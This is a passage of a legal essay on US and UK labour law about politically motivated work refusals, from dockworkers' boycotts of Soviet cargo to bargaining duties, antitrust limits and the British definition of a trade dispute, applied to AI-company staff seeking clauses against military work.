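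### The acid in Jacksonville

In Florida the employer, Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, belonged to the seller through a chain of subsidiaries. The seller, Occidental Petroleum, supplied the Soviet Union with superphosphoric acid, a fertiliser ingredient. Carter's first export restrictions did not cover the acid, but in January 1980 the local ILA branch refused to load it onto three ships.

The terminal company and its parent companies based their case on the collective agreement, in which the union had promised not to strike "for any cause whatsoever" and to take disputes to arbitration. At the companies' request, a federal judge ordered arbitration and, in the meantime, ordered the dockworkers back to work.

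The difficulty was the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which took away federal judges' power to forbid a strike in any case "involving or growing out of any labor dispute". Congress passed it because judges had broken so many strikes with court orders, often because they disapproved of the strikers' aims. Representative James Beck warned that the bill would protect political strikes, and mentioned Belgian unions that had threatened to stop work over military aid to Poland. The House heavily defeated his amendment to let judges stop such strikes.

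The Supreme Court later made an exception in *Boys Markets* (1970). If a union strikes over a grievance it has promised to arbitrate, a judge may halt the strike while the arbitrator decides, because the union is evading its promise. In *Buffalo Forge* (1976) the Court refused to extend the exception to a strike in sympathy with other unions, because the workers had no grievance of their own for an arbitrator to settle. It refused even though the strike may have broken a no-strike clause.

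In a political boycott, an arbitrator can decide whether refusing to load a ship breaks the no-strike clause, but can't settle the dispute that led to the refusal. Here that dispute was over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Judge Alvin Rubin wrote in *New Orleans Steamship Association v. General Longshore Workers* (1980) that "no arbitrator can tell the Soviets to withdraw from Afghanistan". His court, a federal appeals court for the South, therefore threw out the Florida order.

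The Supreme Court upheld that decision by six votes to three in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982). The companies had argued that the 1932 Act did not apply because a protest about Afghanistan was not a labour dispute. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that the companies wanted a ruling on whether their dockworkers had to load a ship, not on Afghanistan, and that this was a dispute about terms of employment whatever the workers' motive.

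Powell, who had written the *Allied* opinion two months earlier, dissented. He thought the majority treated the same quarrel as a labour dispute to apply the 1932 Act, and then as a political dispute to deny the companies the *Boys Markets* exception. Chief Justice Warren Burger found it perplexing that the union had to pay damages to an importer with which it had no contract, while a company with an unequivocal no-strike promise could not get a court order to enforce it.

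The rulings are compatible, though they look odd side by side. Section 303 determines who pays for the harm, while the 1932 Act determines whether a judge may order people back to work before anyone has decided that they broke their agreement. Burger also leaves out of his comparison that the Jacksonville employer could claim damages too, for breach of contract.

### How fast an employer can end a refusal

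*Enjoining Politically Motivated Strikes in Federal Courts*, a law review note on the case, concluded that the ruling was a victory for labour and left the employer in a "precarious position". But events in New Orleans suggest that an employer with a quick arbitration procedure is in little danger.

The ship *Julia L* arrived near New Orleans in late January 1980 to load 177,000 bushels of corn, for which the exporter had a government licence. On 23 January the ILA branches refused to load it. Separate agreements covered the longshoremen, the clerks, and a group that included the waterboys. Each contained a no-strike clause and provided for expedited arbitration. Three arbitrators held hearings on 26 January, after a two-day delay that the unions had requested, and all found that the boycott broke the no-strike clauses.

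The branches still refused, so the employers asked a judge to enforce the awards. The 1932 Act no longer prevents this once an arbitrator has ruled. The judge granted the order, and the *Julia L* soon left with its corn.

Rubin's court upheld only the parts of the order that stayed within the awards. Two of the arbitrators had ruled only on grain for the *Julia L*, so the judge could not extend their awards to later ships. The third arbitrator's award covered any cargo with an export licence. If an arbitrator words an award narrowly, a union can therefore make the employer arbitrate again for each ship.

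In Jacksonville, the employer got its three ships loaded under an order the judge had no power to make. The ships left soon after he issued it, and the appeals court didn't throw it out until September, months later. Because loading takes a day or two and an appeal takes months, a mistaken order can defeat a refusal to load as effectively as a correct one.

Marshall noted that the Act does not protect a purely political stoppage, so an employer may also discipline or dismiss workers who take part, unless its own agreement prevents that.

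The NLRB can ask a court to halt a secondary boycott, and the 1932 Act does not prevent this. The Board's regional director in Boston did so in March 1980. The judge considered the dispute political and refused, and an appeals court let the refusal stand because a Texas court had already denied the Board's request to halt the same boycott. The boycott of imports therefore continued, although under the Supreme Court's 1982 reasoning it had been unlawful all along. It ended only after President Reagan lifted the restrictions on grain in April 1981 and the union advised its members to resume handling Soviet goods.

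### What the boycott cost the union

Judge Skinner (1982) held the union liable to Allied that October. After a trial on damages, the court awarded $8,055,490 plus interest. The sum included lost profits up to January 1984, nearly three years after the boycott ended. The union argued on appeal that the court should not have let Allied's successor company take over the claim. The First Circuit rejected that argument in *Allied Int'l, Inc. v. Int'l Longshoremen's Ass'n* (1987), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. Judge Haight (1988) recounted in *Associated Imports v. Intern. Longshoremen's Ass'n* that an importer of Russian sheet glass also won a ruling that the union was liable.

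Damages under Section 303 can threaten a union's existence. In November 2019 an Oregon jury awarded $93.6 million to the former operator of a Portland container terminal, against the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents dockworkers on the Pacific coast, and its Portland branch. The dispute was over jobs, not foreign policy. Judge Michael Simon recorded that the jury held the Portland branch responsible for 45 per cent of the damages. MHL News' *Jury Hits ILWU With $93.6 Million in Damages* (2019) put the union's assets at just over $8 million. The union filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and later settled for about $20 million.

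A collective agreement cannot remove the risk of a suit by an outsider such as Allied, which never signed the agreement and is not bound by it. A union could still ask for an exception to its no-strike clause, so that members who decline certain work on grounds of conscience do not break the agreement. The ILA's agreements in Boston and Jacksonville already had a similar exception for employees who would not cross a genuine picket line. An exception for conscience might protect members from discipline and the union from a claim by the employer.

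### Whether the ruling suppresses political speech

The ILA argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected its refusal to unload Soviet cargo as a form of protest. Powell rejected the argument in a few sentences. He wrote that the Court had repeatedly denied protection to unlawful secondary picketing, and that conduct "designed not to communicate, but to coerce" deserved even less. He added that union members had many other ways to oppose Soviet policy.

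The remark about coercion is the weakest part of the reply. Gleason's order was a public statement about a foreign government, and the union wanted nothing from Allied. Ten weeks later, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, the Court held that Black residents of a Mississippi county did not have to compensate white merchants for losses from a peaceful boycott, even though the boycott was meant to pressure them. The Court distinguished union boycotts because Congress may restrict them as part of the balance it has struck in labour law.

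The distinction makes some sense. Shoppers in Mississippi were deciding where to spend their own money, while the ILA's power over Boston's docks came partly from federal law, which lets a union bargain for a whole workforce. Congress can reasonably attach conditions to a power it helped to create, and the appeals court in *Allied* objected to the union using that power against neutral firms. But the court also complained of a "random political objective", which sounds more like disapproval of the cause than a neutral rule about conduct.

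Rubin answered more fully that the court orders in New Orleans and Jacksonville did not stop Gleason or any member from speaking, and only prohibited a joint stoppage. They also did not force anyone to work, because each employee "remains free to quit". That freedom is of little help to someone who needs the job, and a refusal clause is meant to spare workers the choice between doing the work and quitting. Mathews also conceded to the Supreme Court that people can give up First Amendment rights by contract, so a union that has signed a broad no-strike clause is unlikely to escape it by appealing to free speech.

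### Later refusals on the West Coast

The ILWU's San Francisco branch, Local 10, boycotted a ship of the Dutch Nedlloyd line in 1977. In October 1984 its executive board voted unanimously not to work the next Nedlloyd ship carrying South African cargo, according to the dissident newsletter Militant Longshoreman (1984). FoundSF's *Bay Area Longshore Workers Fought Against Apartheid* says the members then watched a documentary about apartheid and voted to boycott only the South African goods and unload everything else.

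The *Nedlloyd Kimberley* docked on 24 November. Dockworkers left its South African car parts, steel and wine in the hold for eleven days while hundreds of people demonstrated. The narrower boycott did not affect the owners of the other cargo, but, like the boycott in *Allied*, it was a refusal to handle goods because of where they came from.

The employers' association obtained a court order against the boycott. A later issue of Militant Longshoreman blamed the union's president, Jim Herman, for agreeing with the employers that the boycott was an "illegal work stoppage" in breach of the agreement. The newsletter was campaigning against Herman, but its legal point is plausible. After *Jacksonville*, a court could order an end to a stoppage only once an arbitrator had ruled that it broke the agreement, and a union that admits the breach makes that ruling easy for the employer to get.

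People from outside the union formed the picket lines in the protests against Israeli ships in Oakland. The ban on secondary boycotts applies to unions and their agents, so a picket by community groups does not break it unless the union is behind them. However, the ILWU's agreement excludes demonstrations and protects members who refuse to cross a picket line only if another union has set it up in a dispute with an employer over pay or conditions.

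Dockworkers therefore relied on a different contract term, which lets them refuse work they believe in good faith would endanger their health or safety. If the employer disagrees, an arbitrator can come to the port and rule the same day. In June 2010 an arbitrator agreed that dockworkers could not safely pass a large picket at an Israeli ship in Oakland.

In August 2014, during the war in Gaza, pickets delayed the *Zim Piraeus*, a ship of the Israeli line Zim, for about four days. The ILWU said it had no position on the conflict and was concerned for its members' safety. In June 2021 the *Volans*, which Zim also operated, left Oakland without unloading after dockworkers honoured another community picket. Neither refusal seems to have led to a court ruling against the union.

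The tactic works only if the crowd is big enough to make the entrance look unsafe. If the arbitrator finds the entrance safe, a court can enforce that decision at once. The tactic would also be little use to software engineers, who can usually work from home.

The ILWU used none of these precautions in 2022. On 3 March, a week after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the union announced that its members would not load or unload Russian cargo at any of the 29 US West Coast ports. Much like Gleason's boycott, this was an open union order over a foreign war, but no employer or importer seems to have challenged it in court. Little Russian cargo used those ports, and in April the government barred Russian ships from American harbours. Gleason's boycott had also followed a president's sanctions, but it hit an importer that depended on Russian wood and was prepared to litigate for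 seven years.

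## Whether a US employer must bargain over what it sells and to whom

Unlike dockworkers who refuse to handle another company's cargo, staff whose company makes its own product are more likely to object to their employer's own decisions, and may want to bargain over them. A US employer can refuse. The duty to bargain covers "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", and the Supreme Court's reading of that phrase excludes the choice of product and, almost certainly, the choice of customer. The company may still agree to an end-use clause if section 8(e), the hot cargo ban, allows it, but a union has few lawful ways to press for one.

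### The car workers' demand over prices

American workers made one very large attempt to bargain over a product before the courts had settled whether employers had to. In August 1945, days after Japan surrendered, the United Auto Workers asked General Motors for a 30 per cent raise. Walter Reuther, who led the union's side, wanted the company to pay it without charging more for cars. According to Time's *Finish Fight?*, the union mainly argued that wages should go up and prices should stay down so that everybody in the country could live better. The union admitted that GM might be unable to afford this, but wanted the company to open its books and prove it.

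GM would discuss only pay. In a transcript that History Matters reproduces, Harry Coen, speaking for the company, told Reuther to ask for money for his members and "let the labor statesmanship go to hell for a while". Another union official asked whether GM would talk business if the union helped it apply to the federal price office for a matching rise in car prices. Coen replied that what the office did about prices was "none of your damned business", but the official disagreed because he planned to buy a car.

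The union struck in November. President Truman appointed a board to establish what GM could afford, and *GM Profiteers Defy Investigation* (Preis 1946) reports that the company walked out of the board's hearings on 28 December. Preis was writing for a Trotskyist newspaper, but Meyerson (2023) also describes GM's fury at the idea of a union or a government inspecting its accounts. The board used what evidence it had and concluded that GM could pay 19.5 cents an hour more without raising prices. In his statement of 10 January (Truman Library 1946), Truman explained most of that increase as catching up with the cost of living. The strike lasted 113 days (*UAW Initiates Strike Against General Motors*). GM settled for 18.5 cents and promised nothing about prices.

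Reuther's price demand resembled an end-use clause in that most of the people it would have helped did not work for GM. Although about 225,000 people were on strike and a presidential board agreed with much of the union's arithmetic, the union could not get GM to negotiate over prices.

### The cleaning firm that dropped a nursing home

The leading ruling on the duty to bargain, the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), concerns a firm that stopped serving a customer. First National cleaned and maintained buildings around New York and hired separate staff for each one. About 35 people worked at Greenpark, a Brooklyn nursing home, which reimbursed the firm's labour costs and paid it a weekly fee. That fee had fallen from $500 to $250, and the firm was losing money. On 30 June 1977 it telephoned Greenpark to ask for the fee to be restored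 to $500. On 6 July it wrote that it would leave on 1 August unless Greenpark agreed, and on 25 July it gave final notice.

The staff had voted for a union in March. The union wrote on 12 July to ask for talks and got no answer. On 28 July the firm told the staff that their jobs would end in three days. When the union asked for a delay to discuss the decision, an officer replied that it was final and purely about money. Greenpark would not waive its notice period, and its contract barred it from hiring the cleaners itself for 90 days.

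The NLRB ordered First National to bargain over the decision, and an appeals court enforced the order. The Supreme Court reversed it by seven votes to two. Justice Harry Blackmun sorted management decisions into three classes:

- Decisions with only an "indirect and attenuated impact" on employment. His examples were advertising, financing, and "product type and design". An employer need not bargain over these.
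- Decisions almost entirely about the relationship between employer and employee, such as work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs. An employer must bargain over these.
- Decisions that directly end jobs but are taken for other reasons, such as whether a contract is profitable. An employer must bargain over these only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

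Blackmun put the Greenpark decision in the last class and found that the burden of bargaining outweighed the benefit. He thought the union would mostly try to delay the closure, while management might need speed and secrecy. The union also had nothing to offer on the point in dispute, since only Greenpark could raise the fee. And a firm that could not tell in advance whether it had to bargain might later owe large sums in back pay.

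This makes it harder to argue that an employer must bargain over a customer clause. If an employer can drop a customer without bargaining, even when 35 people lose their jobs, it can presumably take on a customer without bargaining when nobody loses a job. A new military contract rarely ends any jobs, so a court might treat it like a product design decision and never apply the balancing test. Blackmun also compared the decision to leave Greenpark to opening a new line of business, which fairly describes a software company's first military contract. An application clause has the same problem, because a promise never to build targeting software is a promise about product type.

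The firm still had to bargain over the effects of its decision. It accepted this part of the Board's order and agreed on severance pay with the union. Blackmun added that such talks must take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". The effects of a military contract could include who has to move to the project, what security checks they must pass and what happens to anyone who declines. Those are questions of work rules and discipline, over which an employer must bargain. A union can therefore probably make a company bargain over who has to do the work, even if it cannot make it bargain over whether to supply an army. The refusal clause is the only sample clause with a good claim to be a mandatory subject of bargaining.

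### The case for a wider duty

Unions can cite an older ruling that is more favorable to them, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *Fibreboard*. In 1959 Fibreboard, a paper products company in California, told the union of its maintenance workers that a contractor would take over their jobs in a few days. The company expected to save about $225,000 a year. The Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first, and it upheld an order to restart the maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay.

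Chief Justice Earl Warren's reasoning applies to much more than maintenance work. He wrote that the Act was meant to bring "a problem of vital concern to labor and management" into negotiation, because refusals to talk had caused so many strikes. On that view, if a company's engineers are resigning over a weapons contract, that is the sort of problem Congress wanted the two sides to discuss.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but complained that the opinion seemed to require bargaining over any issue that might reasonably divide an employer and its employees. He found it "hardly conceivable" that employers had to negotiate over product design, financing or sales. He wrote that decisions about investment and the basic scope of a business lay "at the core of entrepreneurial control", and he counted "what shall be produced" among the larger questions that the ruling did not address.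 Only two justices joined him, but Blackmun relied on his opinion in 1981, and it has become more influential than the Court's.

The wording of the Act could still allow a duty to bargain over how customers use a product. In 1947 the House of Representatives wanted a fixed list of bargaining subjects, but Congress chose the general phrase instead. Opponents of the list in the House had argued that the right subjects would depend on an industry's traditions and on "the social and political climate at any given time". Employers have since had to bargain over subjects such as profit-sharing plans and clauses against race discrimination. The NLRB might one day decide that, in an industry whose staff care a great deal about how customers use their work, that use has become a condition of employment.

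Critics of the 1981 ruling mostly argued that the Court should have left such decisions to the Board. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the balancing test weighed only management's interests and that the majority had offered no evidence that bargaining would achieve little. He pointed to Chrysler, where concessions by the same car workers' union had helped keep the company in business. Scribner (1982), in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB*, described the ruling as overturning a long-standing Board policy of requiring employers to bargain over partial closures. The policy was less settled than that suggests, because the Board had excused several employers from bargaining over similar decisions since 1971. The argument for trusting the Board is also weaker now, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means.

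Even if these criticisms were right, they would do little to make an end-use clause a mandatory subject of bargaining. Brennan wanted bargaining over closures because closures destroy jobs, and a union that objects to a customer usually cannot argue that the sale will do so. Its best available argument comes from *Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Glass* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a term about outsiders can be a mandatory subject if it "vitally affects" the employees' own conditions. An earlier agreement's minimum rent for trucks driven by their owners qualified because low rents would have undermined the wages of employed drivers.

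A union could try to show that military work brings security vetting, secrecy and personal distress, and so changes the job. But the Court applied the test strictly when a union wanted to bargain over health insurance for people who had already retired, who shared a group plan with current staff. It thought the effect on current staff too speculative, and said that the Board had failed to give the word "vitally" its ordinary meaning. Vetting and distress also affect only the people assigned to the project, so an employer could reply that a refusal clause would address those problems.

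Ordinary bargaining practice does not support a duty to bargain here either. In *Fibreboard*, Warren could cite a survey of 1,687 agreements, about a quarter of which limited subcontracting. But in 1981 Blackmun noted that clauses giving unions a say in decisions about the scope of a business were rare. Clauses about who may buy a product or how it may be used must be even rarer.

### What a union may do about a permissive subject

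A matter outside the duty to bargain is a permissive subject, unless it is illegal. The distinction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp* (1958). In that case the employer, a manufacturer in Ohio, went too far by insisting on two clauses in its first agreement with the car workers' union. One required a secret ballot of all employees on the company's last offer before any strike. The other recognised only the union's local branch, although the employees had chosen the national union to represent them.

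The union refused both clauses and went on strike in March 1953. In April it asked whether the company would drop them if the union accepted everything else. The company said no, and in May the local branch gave in and signed.

Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, accepted that both clauses were lawful and that a court could have enforced them if the union had freely agreed. He also accepted that the company had bargained in good faith over pay and hours. But he concluded that neither clause was about conditions of employment, so the company could propose them but could not insist on them as a condition of an agreement. Insisting on them amounted to refusing to bargain over the subjects the law requires both sides to discuss.

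Unions are under the same duty. A union may propose a customer clause, argue for it and offer something in return, such as a smaller raise. It may not hold up the whole agreement or call a strike to get it. Employees who joined such a strike could lose the Act's protection and their jobs. Whether individuals who protest without a union are protected depends on a different part of the Act. The union's question in April 1953 is a good practical test. A union is probably insisting unlawfully if it would reject an otherwise acceptable agreement only because it lacks the customer clause.

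Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting in part, did not understand how a party could bargain over something without being allowed to insist on it. He feared that negotiators would hold back in case arguing strenuously became an unfair labour practice. His objection has some force, but the rule still leaves unions a good deal of room. A union that strikes over a mandatory subject, such as pay, may settle for less money and a customer clause if the employer offers one. The union is at risk, however, if meeting notes or its own leaflets show that it went on strike to get the clause.

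A company that has agreed to an end-use clause also faces fewer legal consequences for breaking it than for breaking a clause about pay. The Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company had agreed to a health plan that covered its retired workers. After the government introduced Medicare, its health insurance for older people, the company, without the union's consent, offered retirees an alternative if they left the plan. The Board treated this as an unlawful change to the agreement. The Court disagreed, because changing a clause before the agreement expires is an unfair labour practice only if the clause concerns a mandatory subject. If the clause concerns a permissive subject, the remedy is a claim for breach of contract.

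The union is in a weaker position when the employer has only breached a contract than when it has committed an unfair labour practice. A government lawyer prosecutes an unfair labour practice, and the Board can order the employer to undo what it did. For a breach of contract, the union has to bring and pay for its own claim, and a no-strike promise would probably keep it from striking in the meantime.

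The clause is also insecure when the agreement expires. An employer may not unilaterally change pay or hours while negotiating a new agreement, but that rule covers only mandatory subjects. The Court said in 1971 that agreeing to a permissive term once does not oblige either side to bargain over it again. A company could therefore honour a ban on weapons work for three years, let the agreement expire and refuse to discuss renewing the ban, without breaking any law or promise.

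### The antitrust limit

A company that willingly signs an end-use clause may still face an antitrust suit from a third party. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone they injure can sue for three times the loss. Congress has exempted unions that act alone, for instance by striking. Courts have added a narrower exemption for some agreements between unions and employers, because a union that wins the same wage from every firm inevitably stops those firms from competing by paying less.

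The exemption does not protect a union that combines with businesses to control the market for goods, as the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Allen Bradley Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1945). An electricians' union in New York City got local manufacturers of electrical equipment to employ only its members. In return, according to the encyclopedia entry *Allen-Bradley Company v. Local Union #3*, the union promised to strike against or boycott any contractor who did not use the manufacturers' equipment. The arrangement kept out cheaper equipment from outside the city. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the union had broken the Sherman Act, even though it was pursuing its members' interests as wage earners.

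In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court let stand a clause limiting when shops could sell meat. Seven butchers' unions had negotiated an agreement with representatives of 9,000 Chicago retailers that banned the sale of fresh meat before 9 a.m. and after 6 p.m. The grocery chain Jewel Tea signed only because the unions had authorised a strike, and then sued. It argued that it could sell meat in the evening without a butcher present, because most of its stores sold meat ready-packed from self-service counters.

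Justice Byron White, announcing the judgment of the U.S. Supreme Court, asked whether the ban on evening meat sales was "intimately related to wages, hours and working conditions" and decided that it was. The trial judge had found that evening sales would need staff at the counter, so either butchers would have to work later or others would do their work and leave them more to do the next morning. Chicago butchers had worked an 81-hour week before 1919, and in 1962 Jewel's own meat cutters voted 759 to 28 against night work. White added that if shops could sell meat at night without affecting the butchers, Jewel's case would have had "considerable merit".

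He also doubted that either side could have claimed the exemption if the unions had asked Jewel to sell meat at fixed prices and Jewel had agreed. Jewel would not have had to bargain over prices, and the unions could not lawfully have insisted on them. Reuther had made a similar demand twenty years earlier. Three other justices would have exempted agreements on every mandatory subject, regardless of how closely the term was related to the job. That approach would also do little to protect an end-use clause, which is most likely a permissive subject.

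In *Connell Construction Co., Inc. v. Plumbers & Steamfitters Local Union No. 100* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a plumbers' union in Dallas that wanted a building contractor, Connell, to hire only plumbing firms that had signed with the union. The union did not represent Connell's employees or wish to. It put one picket at a Connell site, about 150 workers walked off, and Connell signed under protest. Five justices found that the agreement was not exempt from antitrust law, because it shut firms out of the market even if their lower prices came from efficiency rather than low pay. The union could also have used its control over who got work to favour some firms over others. The Court added that an agreement that breaks section 8(e) can lead to antitrust liability as well as an order from the NLRB.

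### A ban on selling to one class of customer

No court seems to have applied these rulings to a clause that bars sales to one kind of buyer for moral reasons. A court might have to if one of several competing AI companies agreed with its staff's union not to sell to any armed forces, and a military contractor sued.

The union would start in a better position than the Dallas plumbers, because it represents the company's own employees. The Court in *Connell* left open whether a similar restraint might be exempt if it formed part of a lawful collective agreement. Unlike the New York electricians, the union also isn't protecting favoured firms from competition. In *Jewel Tea*, however, White wrote that what mattered was an agreement's "relative impact on the product market and the interests of union members". The contractor would therefore argue that the clause affects the market a great deal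 and the members hardly at all.

The self-service meat counter shows how that argument might go. If the company's engineers have to adapt a model for each military customer, a ban on those sales also determines what work the engineers do, much as the ban on evening sales kept butchers from working evenings. If the army would buy the same access as everyone else, the ban changes nobody's work and looks like a pure restriction on sales. An application clause limited to products that need special engineering would therefore be easier to defend than a customer clause that also rules out the payroll assistant.

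A refusal clause could weaken the union's defence of a sales ban. Jewel argued that the butchers' wish to avoid night work would be fully satisfied if they could go home while the shop stayed open. A contractor could likewise argue that engineers who may decline military projects have no further interest of their own in whether the company sells to an army. The union would have to answer that its members object to contributing at all, including through general work on a model that the army later uses. That moral interest is real, but it is very different from the interests in hours and workload that persuaded White.

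Even without the exemption, the contractor would have to prove an unreasonable restraint of trade, a question the Court in *Connell* sent back to the lower courts. A company acting alone is generally free to turn customers away. Where rival companies sell similar models, one company's promise to its staff does little harm to competition, because the contractor can buy elsewhere. The contractor would probably lose, though a company's lawyers might advise against a clause that could lead to a claim for triple damages.

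The antitrust risk grows as more companies sign. If every leading AI company signed the same clause, an army might have no one to buy from, and the agreements together would look much more like a closed market. A company might well agree to give up military sales only if its rivals have to do the same, and a union that promised this would run the greatest legal risk. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, decided the same day as *Jewel Tea*, the Court ruled that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with one set of employers to impose terms on others, even when the terms are wages. A union that wants the whole industry to stop selling to an army would have to ask each company separately and promise none of them anything about the others.

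## BBC v Hearn and the British definition of a trade dispute

In May 1977 the BBC planned to broadcast the FA Cup Final via a satellite over the Indian Ocean, and viewers in South Africa could receive the signal. The Association of Broadcasting Staff, which represented the BBC's technicians, had a policy of opposing apartheid, and its members threatened not to transmit the pictures.

The BBC sought an injunction, a court order that would make the union call off the action. A British union is safe from such orders only if it acts over a trade dispute, so the judges had to decide whether a quarrel about who could watch a football match was one. Eastwood (2024), in *How could UK workers strike for Palestine?*, recounts that the High Court sided with the union. The union had argued that it was in effect asking for a new contract term excusing its members from the broadcast. The Court of Appeal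 rejected this argument and granted the injunction.

The legal definition at the time was favourable to unions. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations Act 1974*, a dispute between employers and workers had only to be "connected with" terms and conditions of employment or a few related matters, and Lord Justice Roskill thought the phrase "trade dispute" deserved a broad meaning. The union lost because it wanted the BBC to keep the match off South African screens and had not proposed any change to its members' duties. It would have had the same complaint if managers had sent the pictures to the satellite without technicians' help.

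### The clause that Denning suggested

Lord Denning, the presiding judge, described how the union might have won. According to *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, a summary of the case, he imagined the union asking the BBC to consider a clause under which "our members are not bound to take part" in any broadcast that people in South Africa might see, because the members found this obnoxious. He thought the union might have a trade dispute if the BBC then rejected the clause or refused to discuss it.

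This is the sample refusal clause, limited to one country. The BBC could have agreed to it and still shown the match in South Africa if it found willing staff. Denning also held that terms and conditions of employment include terms that both sides follow in practice but haven't written into the contract. A union could therefore ask for an understanding instead of a formal amendment.

Eastwood, a university teacher who stresses that he is not a lawyer, calls the passage an "intriguing loophole" and thinks the union needed only "a bit more forward planning". He suggests that civil servants who process arms export licences could demand a similar clause today. But Denning was describing a hypothetical dispute, and English judges do not have to follow such remarks. Parliament has also narrowed the definition of a trade dispute since then.

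### A television series and a tanker

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, returned to Denning's judgment twice in 1982. In *Hadmor Productions Ltd and Others v Hamilton and Another*, officials of another television union had threatened that members at Thames Television would "black", or refuse to transmit, a series about popular musicians made by an outside firm, Hadmor. Thames had not replaced thirteen people who had left one of its studios, and most of the sixty who remained had nothing to do. The members feared redundancies if outside firms took more of the work.

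A judge refused Hadmor an injunction, Denning's court granted one, and the Lords reversed Denning. Lord Diplock relied partly on Denning's own wide reading of "terms and conditions" in the BBC case. The decision gives only limited support to a union with moral objections, because nobody at Thames had asked for a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. The members were protecting their own jobs, much like the Philadelphia carpenters who refused factory-cut doors.

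The Lords were warier in *Universe Tankships Inc. of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation (Marine)* (1982). The federation (ITF), an alliance of transport unions, was campaigning against owners who registered ships in countries such as Liberia and paid their crews badly. In July 1978 tug crews at Milford Haven in Wales refused to move the tanker *Universe Sentinel*. After eleven days the owners paid the ITF $80,000 and signed its agreements. They then sued to recover the $6,480 that had gone to a seafarers' welfare fund, arguing that the ITF had obtained it by duress.

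Both sides accepted the definition of a trade dispute as a guide to which union demands were legitimate. By three votes to two, the Lords held that the welfare payment was not connected with the crew's terms of employment, and the owners got it back. Lord Diplock gave the example of a union that makes a shipowner contribute to a fund for guerrillas in El Salvador. He and Lord Cross agreed that this would not become a trade dispute even if the union had the promise written into every sailor's contract. Cross wrote that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer "inserts appropriate terms into the contracts of employment".

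This could be read as a rejection of Denning's suggestion, but the two can be reconciled. A payment to guerrillas does not change a sailor's work on board, whereas a right to sit out certain broadcasts changes a technician's work. On that reading, an AI company's engineers could still demand a refusal clause, but they could not turn a customer clause into an employment matter by having the company repeat it in each engineer's contract. However, Cross was concerned with what a dispute is about "in reality", and a judge who follows him may ask whether the union cares about its members' duties at all.

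### Section 244 as it stands

Parliament narrowed the definition in 1982, and section 244 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* contains the current version. The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and it must relate "wholly or mainly" to at least one of these matters:

- terms and conditions of employment, or physical working conditions
- hiring, dismissal, or the suspension of people or their duties
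- how the employer divides work between workers or groups of workers
- discipline
- membership of a union
- facilities for union officials
- procedures for negotiating or consulting about any of the matters above

The list does not include the employer's customers or products. A refusal clause fits the list well, under both the first item and the item on discipline. A consultation clause is less secure than it looks, because the last item covers only procedures about the other six. A union could probably strike for talks about who will have to work on a military contract, but not for talks about whether the company should sign it.

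If a company suspends engineers for refusing a project, a strike to get them reinstated would be about discipline. Eastwood suggests something similar about staff punished for speaking out on Palestine. But a court could still conclude that the strike was mainly about the project.

Under subsection (3), a dispute may relate to matters outside the United Kingdom only if its outcome is likely to affect, in one of the listed ways, the people taking action in Britain. A strike by BBC staff against apartheid as such would fail this test, because the end of apartheid would not have altered their jobs, but a strike for Denning's clause would pass, because winning would change what they could be told to do.

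Subsection (4) protects a union when the employer gives in to its threat before any dispute arises. The law treats the threat as if it had been made over a trade dispute, but only if the employer's resistance would have led to one. The subsection therefore does not help a union that has threatened to strike over a customer.

### What the dispute is mainly about

The change from "connected with" to "wholly or mainly" soon decided a case involving Mercury, a private company the government had licensed in the early 1980s to compete with British Telecom. The Post Office Engineering Union, which represented British Telecom's engineers, opposed competition and privatisation, and told its members not to connect Mercury to the network. It argued that Mercury threatened their jobs.

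In November 1983 the Court of Appeal decided in *Mercury v Scott-Garner* that this defence would probably fail. A court had to ask why there was a dispute as well as what had set it off. According to XpertHR's *Industrial action*, the judges concluded from the union's letters and documents that it probably could not show that fear of redundancy, rather than its political objections to government policy, had caused the dispute. Under the 1974 definition, a genuine connection with jobs might have been enough.

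Judges make most rulings of this kind at an urgent hearing before the strike, where they consider how likely the union is to prove a trade dispute at a full trial. They have to rely largely on correspondence. A union that campaigned for months to end a military contract and first mentioned its members' duties in the week of the ballot would give its employer the same kind of evidence.

In two later cases, the courts were more favourable to unions with mixed motives. In 2004 the Chancellor of the Exchequer announced cuts across the public service, and the Public and Commercial Services Union called a national strike. One of the employers was the Learning and Skills Council, a public body that set its own terms of employment and had already finished cutting jobs. The union asked the council for six guarantees, in a request it had copied almost word for word from a letter to the head of the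 civil service. The council called the dispute a sham that the union had attached to a wider campaign.

In *Learning & Skills Council v The Public and Commercial Services Union* (2004), the union wanted a promise that there would be no further job cuts or transfers, and the council replied that it had no proposals for any. In the High Court, Mr Justice Pitchers held that the union was entitled to treat the difference as a genuine dispute, and he refused to stop the strike. An AI company would likewise leave a demand for a refusal clause unmet if it replied that it had no military projects planned.

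In 2016 the National Union of Teachers called a one-day strike at 92 sixth-form colleges, which teach pupils aged 16 to 19. It wanted the education secretary to increase the colleges' funding, although they had already agreed to a 1 per cent pay rise. The minister called the strike political. According to Casemine's *The Secretary of State for Education v. National Union of Teachers (NUT)*, the judge accepted that the strike had political aspects, but found its main purpose was to protect the teachers' pay, conditions and jobs. He relied on subsection (2) of section 244, which allows some disputes with a minister if only the minister's powers can settle them.

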